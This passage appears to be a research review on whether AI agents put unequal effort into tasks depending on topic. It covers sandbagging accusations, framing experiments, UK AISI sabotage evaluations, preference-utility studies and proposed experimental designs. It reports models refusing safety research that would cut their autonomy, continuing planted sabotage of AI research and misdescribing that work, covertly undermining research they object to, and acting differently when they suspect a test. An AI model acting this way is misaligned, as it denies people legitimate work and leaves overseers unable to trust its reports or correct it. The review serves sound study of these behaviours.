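This limit lowers the model's ability in certain areas, and therefore the best score it could reach there. Under Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a model that reached this lower score would still be using all its ability. A disappointing kernel from Fable 5.2 is thus poor evidence of low effort unless Opus 5.5 does clearly better on the same task.

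Disclosure did not satisfy all critics. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, replied to Arbus that a company commits sabotage if it silently makes a model worse at tasks that compete with its own business. Sweeney considered openly declared refusals different but still not good. This dispute over what a company owes its customers is separate from the self-relevance hypothesis, which concerns what an agent does with the abilities it has left.

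One pre-launch test counts against the idea that the model withholds effort on all AI research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this mainly on strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement dates from September 23 and concerns an early version, so the released model may behave differently.

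### Research tests that ended without an experiment

*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. For a research agent, stopping before the first experiment looks like a plain failure of effort.

The figure is secondhand, and on its own it doesn't show what the tests required or why the model stopped. An agent may skip an experiment because it considers the answer obvious, expects the experiment to fail, thinks the budget is too small, or objects to the research. Only the last reason would have much to do with self-relevance. The percentage should also be compared with the rate on other subjects. If the model quit equally often on chemistry projects of similar length and difficulty, the subject of AI would not explain why it quit.

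There is some reason to suspect a general habit of stopping early. In Goodhart Labs' arithmetic experiment, Fable 5.2 stopped within three minutes in 32% of runs even when no forbidden shortcut was available. The two percentages come from very different tasks, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but the arithmetic result shows that this model sometimes stops early on work with no special connection to AI.

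### Changing what the agent knows about its code

Xinya Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) is the most direct experiment to come out of the dispute. Du kept the tasks the same and changed only what the agent learned about the use of its code. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes the full set of 855 sessions, which used four versions of the prompt:

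| Version | What the agent reads about its code | What it reads about review |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training data | It will become training data for a new model | Nothing |
| Training data, unreviewed | It will become training data for a new model | No human will review it |
| Training data, staff review | It will become training data for a new model | A staff engineer reviews every line and signs off by name |

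Most of the work came from KernelBench, a benchmark in which the agent speeds up part of a neural network by writing GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. A session passed only if its kernel compiled, gave correct results on fresh random inputs and ran faster than the original code. When scoring sessions, Du ignored what the agent said about its own success.

The first run used eight network architectures and a 20-minute limit. The pass rate was 0.92 with the plain prompt and 0.69 with the "training data, unreviewed" prompt, although measures of work per session were 42% to 62% higher with the second prompt. On its own, this result could support the accusers, because the agent delivered fewer working kernels after learning that they would help train a new model.

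The time limit offers a simpler explanation. According to KIberblick's account of the first version of the report, 5% of plain sessions hit the limit, compared with 39% of unreviewed ones. That 34-percentage-point rise is more than enough to account for the 23-point fall in the pass rate. Five of the seven interrupted sessions that had saved a kernel still passed, so some had already finished the job. Arbus also pointed out that the limit affected the versions unevenly.

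Du then repeated the design on 36 new architectures. This time the unreviewed version's pass rate was only 7% lower, with a 95% interval from 25% lower to 11% higher, so the data are compatible with a sizeable loss, no loss or a small gain. The version that mentioned training data but not review did worse than the unreviewed one. If each added sentence had made the agent hold back more, the unreviewed version should have done worse.

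With a 60-minute limit, roughly nine in ten kernels passed under every version. The unreviewed sessions still took 25% longer than the plain ones and used 22% more turns. So once the agent had time to finish, the drop in success disappeared but the extra work remained.

The second task was to find and fix a bug that Du had planted in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Du reran each repaired script for 2,500 steps and accepted the repair if the model's error on unseen text fell within the range that the correct script produced. All 162 sessions succeeded, so this task could show a difference in effort but not a loss of quality. In the first batch of 81, the average number of turns rose from 4.8 with the plain prompt to 5.7 with the unreviewed one, but the median session took about 91 seconds with both.

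As Du notes, these results count against sandbagging because the agent did more work, not less. An agent could sabotage a project by wasting time, and under a 20-minute limit that would look just like the first run. But such an agent should also have found a way to fail with 60 minutes available, and this one rarely failed. However, the pass rate would miss an agent that delivered acceptable but mediocre kernels, because a kernel that beats the original by 5% passes just as one that doubles its speed does.

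The effect is also small compared with the gaps that prompted the inquiry. A factor of 1.25 would lengthen a three-minute run to less than four minutes. If session times vary as much as costs did in Smékal's reruns, a plain session would take longer than an unreviewed one in about three of every ten pairs. Users comparing single sessions had almost no chance of detecting an effect this size, and the dramatic failures they reported must have had some other cause.

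### Why the experiment does not isolate self-relevance

The "training data, unreviewed" version changes at least three things. It connects the code to a new AI model, which is self-relevance in a broad sense. It raises the stakes, because a mistake could affect what that model learns. It also removes the person who might catch the mistake. An agent with no interest in AI could respond to the higher stakes and lack of review by checking its work more carefully, and so could a conscientious human programmer.

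The staff-review version has the same mention of training data, plus a promise that a named engineer will check every line. Those sessions ran slightly shorter than the plain ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the mention of training data alone slowed the agent down, they should have run longer too. The absence of a reviewer is therefore the likelier cause of the extra work, perhaps because the agent does the checking it would otherwise leave to someone else.

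The data also fit another explanation: the mention of training data might add work while the promise of a reviewer removes about as much, so that the two effects cancel out. To rule this out, Du would need a version with no connection to AI, in which the agent learns only that nobody will review its code. A commenter on Hacker News asked for this control. Similarly, a version in which the code goes into something like hospital billing software could match the stakes without being relevant to the agent itself.

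A more basic problem with using the experiment to settle the November accusations is that both tasks are machine-learning work in all four versions. An agent that disliked building AI could recognise a nanoGPT script without a sentence about training data, and it would hold back in the plain version too. Comparing the versions would then show no difference, however large the effect. Detecting the effect would require equally hard programming tasks from outside AI.

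The results also cover only part of what users complained about. In the first 295 sessions, Du tested only Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2 or models from other companies. The script that checked the kernels in the first run contained comments about the purpose of the study. Every version had the same comments, but they could have affected the agent more when the prompt also mentioned training data. Du calls the study preliminary.

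### Research on the model itself

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), comes closer to varying self-relevance directly. Models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and each scenario asked the assistant to monitor, change or improve a model's behaviour. In some scenarios that model had the same name as the assistant, so the assistant was working on itself. In others it was an "experimental candidate model" with a different name.

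The researchers also varied the projects' aims. Some projects tried to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself or to change its values. Others had ordinary aims, such as better performance in maths. This matters because a model may object to a project's aim regardless of which model the project would change.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5). An automated grader flagged some attempts, but all those the researchers reviewed were false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. They frequently turned down work that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training or deployment. The researchers attribute the refusals mainly to the aim of the research.

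This is good evidence that some models responded to AI research in ways that depended on its purpose, and a refusal is about as little effort as an agent can make. But it does not isolate the effect of self-relevance. The researchers acknowledge that even when the project concerned another model, the assistant could infer that the improved model would replace it. Every scenario was about AI, so there was no comparison with research on other subjects, such as dog behaviour. The study also measured refusal and sabotage, not how much work an agent puts into a task it accepts.

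The model that played the user also complicated the results. It had been told to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. A maths project became a project to make models solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and some models refused. The researchers therefore added scenarios without this pressure. An evaluator without such scenarios could easily mistake an objection to a dubious request for reluctance to work on AI.

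*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a follow-up by UK AISI with 297 scenarios, reports almost no refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview, and again no spontaneous sabotage by any model. All the models sometimes completed only part of a task, which could reflect low effort, limited ability or a problem with the scenario. The drop in refusals suggests that the earlier hesitation was specific to particular models, not a general result of asking an AI to work on AI.

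AISI also gave the models records of projects in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work as something other than what its reasoning described. Anthropic has published transcripts in which models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covertly undermined AI research that they objected to. Current models can therefore behave as users alleged, and the behaviour is not unique to Claude. These cases are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary projects, because AISI's records were artificial and the models in Anthropic's transcripts objected to the research.

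### Suspicion of a test

Work on AI safety also looks like a test. When Souly and colleagues asked models to tell evaluations from real use, the models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real programming sessions. UK AISI found in its follow-up that every model could reliably tell the two apart when asked. If an agent works harder or refuses less because it suspects someone is watching, that suspicion, rather than the subject, could explain a difference between AI research and other work.

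The problem may be growing. Anthropic checks the internals of its latest models for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. According to cheema, it found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct for the suspicion when comparing a model's effort across subjects.

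### Questions about AI minds

The case that agents put extra effort into work about AI minds is weaker still, because it rests on arguments about training rather than on measurements. Du's tasks were about code, and AISI's were about changing or monitoring models. None of these studies measures how many sources an agent opens or how long it searches when the topic is AI welfare or consciousness, and none isolates a task's relevance to the agent itself as a cause of more or less effort.

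A single long report on AI consciousness would not fill this gap, because any competent report on the subject has many positions to cover. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness is, which systems could have it and what would count as evidence. A report on crab pain raises many of the same disputes, so it is a better comparison than one on peat fires. An even better test would keep the whole question fixed and change only the name of the AI system. An agent with a special interest in itself should then do more work when the name is its own.

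## Whether a model's preferences change how hard it works

Wording, training data and poor early search results could all produce unequal effort in an agent with no preferences. A motivational explanation requires that the agent ranks some outcomes or subjects above others, and that this ranking affects how much work it does. Models choose between outcomes quite consistently, which is good evidence that they have such a ranking. The motivational and non-motivational explanations differ on whether the ranking also affects effort.

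### How choices become a ranking

The usual method for measuring a model's preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They described two states of the world to a model, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options swapped, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. A model that always answers "A" therefore picks each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent.

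The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool that psychologists developed for human comparisons. It assumes that the value of an outcome fluctuates from one choice to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a model picks a new library over a new swimming pool in 73 of 100 comparisons, and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. Since Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, the library's utility is 0.6 higher than the pool's. (These figures are invented, and the unit has no meaning outside the ranking.)

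Some pair of utilities will fit a model's choices between any two options, so testing the fit requires a third. If the pool's utility is also 0.6 higher than a car park's, with the same variance, the model should choose the library over the car park about 88% of the time, because Φ(1.2) is 0.88. If it usually chose the car park instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities would fit them. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models about 500 outcomes and found that these cycles were rarer in larger models, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest.

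A utility of this kind summarises answers to questions. The model never has to do anything to bring an outcome about, so even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't show that the model would work for what it ranks highly. Some evidence suggests that the rankings don't carry over to other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in preference questionnaires with their moves in strategic games. The models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games.

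### Advice, refusals and accuracy

At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the link between models' preferences and behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They used five leading models, which they did not name, and 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared every pair of recipients and separately ranked 36 of them in a list. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

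In new conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice matched their preferences almost perfectly (0.94 to 0.98). This match is less impressive because the researchers had measured preferences with nearly the same question, asking which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world".

Refusals give stronger evidence that preferences can affect behaviour. The researchers resubmitted each donation question up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts when they liked the recipients less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A model that refuses because of its preferences could therefore produce a very short report.

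Slama and colleagues tested performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named recipient. If preferences improved performance, the model should answer more accurately for recipients it preferred.

| Model | Correlation between preference and accuracy, 9,427 questions | Same, 3,270 other questions |
|---|---|---|
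| A | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Models B and C did better for recipients they preferred, and Model D did worse for those it preferred. Model D's result passed the researchers' preregistered threshold only on the smaller set. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The differences were tiny even where the correlations were strong. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred.

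On BoolQ, the models also had almost no way to work longer for one recipient than for another, because the prompt asked for a single word and the researchers had kept their reasoning to a minimum. A recipient's name might shift a few borderline answers without the model trying any harder.

The agentic tests more closely resemble the work that varies between topics. Agents with a command line, Python and web search attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of security puzzles. In the prompt, Slama and colleagues promised donations to one of each model's five most preferred or five least preferred recipients. They found no significant difference in success for any model on either benchmark.

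They warn that these tests could have missed a small effect. Each model made 2,650 runs on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference between preferred and dispreferred recipients would be up to about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench. The tests would not detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, though they should have detected a large one.

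Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs something done. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to determine how a model orders a list but too weak to change much else.

Preferences can influence a model's choices even when it should ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models that a group of friends wanted a tiebreaker between two leisure activities, and asked for a completely random pick. The picks still correlated with the models' own preferences, at 0.81 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. Preferences thus clearly affect which option a model picks or recommends, but the evidence that they affect how well it does a fixed piece of work is much weaker.

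### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly by using preferred outcomes as rewards. They first replicated the ranking method with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were lives saved among people of various religions or countries, animals saved, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

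The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated text from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. For example, GPT-5.4 mini could be writing to save 60 giant pandas in one version and a single cockroach in the other.

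Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the offers. They read every pair in both orders, and the majority decided. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half of the pairs were ties, so the preferred outcome's wins exceeded its losses by only about 1% of all pairs.

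Zhou and Ackerman used the same writing tasks and judges to test three other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do its best against no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
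| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation described the text as extremely important and asked for "the maximum care and effort". It improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, after a correction for the number of tests. The word "world-class" improved it in 10, and a preferred outcome improved it in none. The exhortation worked least well on translation, where the text written with it won 61.8% of comparisons, against more than 80% on each of the other tasks.

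Text length shows the same pattern, and it is a more direct, if crude, measure of effort than a judge's opinion. The exhortation added an average of 17 words to essays, 14 to grant abstracts and 66 to incident reports. A preferred outcome added less than one word to essays, about five to abstracts and two to incident reports.

### What the controls rule out

Zhou and Ackerman also tested their rewards on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The models solved 57.7% of the problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no reward. But according to Ackerman's post *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a strongly worded demand for the model's best effort hadn't raised scores on this benchmark either. If no prompt can raise the scores, the test couldn't show whether models try harder for rewards they prefer.

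*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on hard academic benchmarks. The same caution applies here, because without evidence that some other prompt could raise those scores, we can't tell whether the models were indifferent to the tips or already doing as well as they could.

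The writing tasks don't have this problem. The exhortation improved the texts, so the models must have had room to write better, and the judges must have been able to detect the improvement.

The models did read the sentence about the sponsor, and what it said could change their work. When the sponsor's reward was a harmful outcome, such as funding for bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, the texts that remained after the researchers removed refusals were worse than those written for a competition with no stated reward. They were also 15 to 25 words shorter in the three tasks other than translation.

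Another possibility is that any decent reward makes a model try harder, so that preferred and dispreferred outcomes raise quality equally. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman compared preferred outcomes with a competition that offered nothing. The chance of winning did not rise reliably with the utility of the reward, even for outcomes such as saving 1,000 people. Letting the models reason before writing didn't produce an effect on essays either.

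The results for harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion that preferences don't affect effort. Models presumably rank a bioweapon very low, and they wrote worse when doing well would fund one. Ackerman's post describes a similar pattern in the pairs of outcomes ranked furthest apart. The preferred side won 57.3% of those comparisons, apparently because models wrote worse for policies they disliked rather than better for policies they liked.

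One explanation is that models try less hard when they dislike an outcome, but no harder when they like it. Another is that developers train models not to assist with harm, and a half-hearted essay is a weaker form of refusal. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment can't separate the two. They chose the harmful outcomes because models had probably been trained against them, and didn't check each model's ranking. Neither explanation would account for a three-minute report on peat fires, which isn't a harmful subject, but either might matter for a topic such as nerve agents.

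### Whether the models believed the offer

A language model offered a panda rescue in return for an essay might well conclude that the sponsor doesn't exist, since no model has ever received such a reward. If so, the experiment shows only that models won't work for a reward they don't expect to get. A human writer who cares about pandas might ignore the same offer for the same reason.

Ackerman replied to this objection in the comments on the post. Harmful outcomes were presented in exactly the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, so the models seem to have taken the offers seriously. When the models reasoned before writing, they rarely mentioned suspecting that the competition was fake, and more often seemed to accept it as real.

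The reply is only partly convincing. A model could respond to talk of bioweapons whether or not it believed in the sponsor, because developers train models to be careful with such text even in fiction. The model's written reasoning is better evidence, but other language models judged how credulous it was, and a model may have doubts it doesn't write down. Giving the model a reward it can see after good work would test belief more directly than improving the description of a reward.

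Disbelief would also weaken the usual interpretation of the rankings. The questions that produce them are no more believable than the competition, since a model's answer does not save a panda. If a model's choices in an obvious hypothetical are evidence of its preferences, its indifference to an equally hypothetical reward should be too.

### Quality and persistence

Unequal effort between research topics is mostly a difference in when an agent stops, so persistence may be the behaviour to measure. Judges who compare two finished texts can tell which is better, but not how long the writer would have kept going. An essay also has a natural end, where even a model that cared a great deal about the result would have to stop.

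Betley and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences change how hard it works in an exploratory experiment. They gave a model access to a Bitcoin wallet and asked it to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the model tried before it gave up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, three times, waiting 30 seconds after the first attempt and a minute after the second, and then asked the user what to do.

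All three models persisted longer for some recipients than for others. The researchers also asked each model how much it would like a small donation to go to each recipient. The correlation between this preference and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is the best evidence so far that preferences affect effort. The task and the errors were the same for every recipient, and the model decided when to stop. The experiment also needed no promised reward, because the model liked or disliked the transfer itself.

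The evidence is still fairly weak. Each model had 50 runs per recipient but only about 15 recipients. With 15 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, and only Claude's clearly does. Caution could also explain part of the pattern. GPT-5.5 refused in nearly every run involving an American political party or campaign. The researchers excluded refusals, but a model reluctant to make a payment may agree to it and then treat the first few errors as a reason to stop.

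A further condition let the models choose the recipient. Claude and Gemini tried harder in this condition than for any fixed recipient, including the ones they tended to choose, so having the choice itself seems to have made them more persistent. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect. In 68% of its free-choice runs, Gemini kept trying until the researchers cut it off after 300 turns and about 149 attempts.

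Retrying a failed payment 149 times is not useful work and takes no new ideas, so an agent that does it may not be as persistent when it has to think of another search. But the result shows why finding no effect on writing quality can't settle whether preferences change how hard agents work when they decide for themselves when to stop.

### Liking an outcome and being interested in a topic

Slama and colleagues, and Zhou and Ackerman, kept the task the same and varied what would happen if the model succeeded. When effort differs across topics, the task itself changes and nobody offers a reward. Just as a person can enjoy a crossword without caring about the prize, a model could research giant pandas at greater length than cockroaches while being indifferent to whether a sponsor saves pandas.

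Models have consistent preferences among tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models perform the tasks they picked and found that the models chose shorter versions more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. A commenter on Ackerman's post cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares stated motivation with choice of task, as evidence that preferences drive behaviour. Ackerman replied that when a model rates how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. A preference for a topic could likewise reflect familiarity, in which case training data would still explain the difference in effort.

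The null results therefore count most strongly against the version of the motivational explanation in which an agent works harder on a topic because it wants the good that a report might do. They are much weaker evidence against a version in which something about the subject itself keeps the agent working. Du's experiment on Claude Code doesn't test that second version, because the kind of work stayed the same.

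### Long tasks with no fixed end

None of these studies measured whether an agent's preferences changed how long it researched an open-ended question. Zhou and Ackerman's models each wrote one short text without tools. Slama and colleagues used agents, but scored them on correct answers. Their GAIA tasks needed fewer than five steps, and they chose Cybench puzzles that the models usually solved. An agent that finds the answer early has no reason to continue, however strongly it prefers the recipient.

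The stopping rule from the tractability explanation shows why long tasks could behave differently. In that rule, a preference affects effort through V, the value of success. If the agent in the earlier example valued both reports twice as much, it would spend about a third longer on the promising one, tidal power (87 minutes instead of 66), and eight times as long on the unpromising one, peat fires (24 minutes instead of three).

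The rule predicts that V has little effect on a short writing task, because the agent has to finish the text anyway. It also predicts that a preference too weak to improve a grant abstract might still determine whether an agent runs a third search after two poor ones. Agents may not follow the rule.

The choice of models and test settings leaves another gap. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models available because of cost, and they ran most of their tests with reasoning switched off. Slama and colleagues also kept reasoning to a minimum. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models grow, but nobody has shown whether larger models also act on them more. Betley and colleagues tested stronger models and found an effect, but they also used a different task, so it's unclear whether the models or the task made the difference.

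## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

A long report on tidal power and a short one on peat fires are consistent with all five explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. Taken alone, each explanation then predicts a different pattern:

| Proposed cause | New wording, same subject | Subject rarer in training data, same task | Lower stated chance of success | Tested model's name replaces another system's |
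|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, settings or routing | Effort changes | No change | No change | No change |
| Training-data density | No change | Effort changes, in either direction | No change | Change only if training data covers one system more |
| Perceived tractability | No change | Change only if the rarer subject looks harder | Effort changes, and drops if success looks hopeless | No change |
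| Self-relevance | No change | No change | No change | Effort changes |
| Preference among topics | No change | Change only if the model prefers familiar subjects | No change | Change only if the model prefers work about itself |

Preference has no column because researchers can't change what a model prefers by editing the prompt. They have to measure its preferences separately and test whether they predict effort after controlling for the other causes.

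### Changing only the words

To test for a wording effect, a researcher writes several versions of the same request, fixes them before the first run and uses every version with every topic. Weinberger and Hozez did this. Nine of their 18 prompt variants kept the objective, acceptance criteria and test command word for word, so that only the added clause could change the agent's behaviour. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, similarly says that variants should share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A version that asks for a table instead of an essay sets a different task.

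The topic prompts should differ only in the subject noun. Replacing "the economics of tidal power" with "peat fires" changes the breadth of the question as well as its subject.

Each run should also start in a new conversation. If a pipeline has to cover several topics in one session, each topic should appear in each position equally often. Four topics need only four orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), and averaging over them removes any advantage from coming first.

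An accidental difference in prompt wording can make a comparison inconclusive. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two agents on statistical modelling tasks. For one agent on one task, the prompt wording differed between the conditions the researchers had planned to compare, so they could describe the result but not draw conclusions from it.

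### Changing how familiar the subject is

Some developers publish their models' training text. For these models, a researcher can count how many documents mention each topic instead of relying on Wikipedia page views. Searching only for the topic's name can miss relevant documents, because an article may discuss smouldering bogs without using the phrase "peat fires". Counting documents also does not solve the earlier problem that well-covered subjects tend to be more important and have better sources.

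A researcher can test whether background knowledge affects effort by taking thirty real documents about tidal power on the Rance and making a second set with invented names for the river, the companies and the technology. The agent gets one set and no web access. Both sets contain the same facts and support an equally good report, but the model has background knowledge about only the real subject. Chen and colleagues disguised code in much the same way. As they did, the researcher should also rename a subject that was not in the model's training data, to measure how much work the strange names add by themselves.

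The documents have to match in quality as well as number. *DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents documents that were less relevant, trustworthy or accurate. Agents built on GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at higher effort settings, while most of the specialised open-weight models made few searches, and that number changed little. These findings are exploratory, but they count against the idea that poor early search results make every agent give up. A worse set of documents on peat fires would probably have made the GPT agents search more.

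The most direct test is to control the training data. A researcher could train two copies of a small model, one on 10,000 documents about tidal power and 100 about peat fires, and the other with those numbers reversed. If each copy worked longer on the subject it had seen more often, the density of the training data would be the cause, because nothing else would differ between the copies. The main drawback is that a model small enough to train twice may be too weak to do research for an hour.

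### Changing the stated chance of success

To test the tractability explanation, the researcher keeps the task the same and changes how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed. For example, the researcher might tell the agent that 1, 10 or 19 of 20 earlier attempts succeeded. Only the number differs between the prompts, so a difference in effort should come from the number. The middle level is necessary because the stopping rule predicts little work on both hopeless and easy tasks. An agent that followed the rule perfectly might do the same amount of work at 1 in 20 as at 19 in 20, in which case the effect would appear only at 10 in 20.

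Some of these statements would be false, and an agent might find that out as it works. A researcher can avoid this problem by using two true statements about the same task, such as "a small model solved this in 10% of attempts" and "a large model solved this in 90% of attempts".

Researchers can also vary whether success is actually possible. *ImpossibleBench* makes ordinary programming tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. Pairing the possible and impossible versions of a task with a statement that success is likely or unlikely gives four conditions. An agent that relies on the statement will put less effort into the possible task when told that success is unlikely. An agent that judges the task for itself will ignore the statement and stop working on the impossible task once it finds the contradiction.

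To check that the statement changed the model's expectation, the researcher has to ask the model to estimate its chance of success. The model should get the same prompt in a new conversation and stop after giving its estimate, because asking in the middle of a task might lead the agent to reconsider whether to continue. If the statement lowers the estimate but not the effort, the model's expectations don't govern how hard it works. If it changes the effort but not the estimate, the agent is probably responding to a cue.

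### Changing which system the task names

A test of self-relevance needs one question that makes sense for several subjects, such as "What evidence would show whether X can suffer?" X could be the tested model, a rival company's model, a shore crab or a thermostat. Comparing the model's effort on the first two shows whether it treats questions about itself differently from questions about other AI. Comparing the rival model with the crab separates the effect of asking about AI from the effect of asking about any possible mind. The thermostat shows how much work the model does when the question has an easy answer.

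The question about one model may still require more work than the question about the other, because more has been written about it. Testing both models on both questions solves most of this problem. Suppose they write these numbers of output tokens (all invented):

| | Question about Claude Fable 5.2 | Question about GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 writes | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writes | 24,000 | 20,000 |

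Fable writes 1.5 times as much about itself as about Sol. But Sol also writes 1.2 times as much about Fable as about itself, which suggests that the question about Fable takes more work to answer. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, the combined effect of self-relevance in the two models.

This calculation can use only ratios within each model. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well research agents organise scientific papers, warns that effort settings aren't comparable between companies. A "high" setting may mean quite different amounts of work for Fable and Sol, so the 30,000 and the 24,000 can't be compared directly.

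Each model may also have learned more about its own family in training, and the effect of that knowledge would look like an effect of self-relevance. To remove that advantage, the researcher can write documents about an invented system, K-7, and tell the model in half of the runs that it is K-7 and in the other half that K-7 is another company's product. The question, the documents and the name are identical in every run. The model may not believe that it is K-7, so the researcher should ask it at the end of each run which system it is.

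### Measuring preference, and checking that effort can change

To test whether preference explains the unequal effort, the researcher has the model choose between pairs of topics in separate sessions before the experiment, fits a ranking to the choices, and checks whether the ranking predicts the model's effort on each topic.

The experiment also needs a change known to raise effort, as Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation did for writing tasks. For agents, this can be the effort setting that Sun and colleagues varied. If raising the setting doesn't increase the number of pages an agent opens, page counts probably can't reveal a preference either.

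### A crossed design with 1,000 runs

Before testing any single cause, it helps to know how much of the variation in effort belongs to the topics at all. Suppose a researcher picks 40 topics, writes five versions of the prompt and runs every combination five times, which makes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 runs. The design is "crossed" because every topic appears with every wording. The effort in each run then follows

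$$\ln E_{twr} = \mu + a_t + b_w + c_{tw} + e_{twr}$$

Here E is the number of output tokens in run r of topic t with wording w, and μ is the average of its logarithm over all runs. The term a is how much the topic raises or lowers effort, b is the same for the wording, c is any extra effect of a particular wording on a particular topic, and e is chance variation. This is called a mixed-effects model because it combines a fixed quantity, μ, with random ones, whose variances are estimated. Messing uses a larger mixed-effects model for benchmark scores, adding terms for the judge and the language model's randomness setting.

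These invented variances show how such an experiment might turn out:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.50 | 50% | 2.03 |
| Wording | 0.05 | 5% | 1.25 |
| Particular wording on a particular topic | 0.20 | 20% | 1.56 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 25% | 1.65 |

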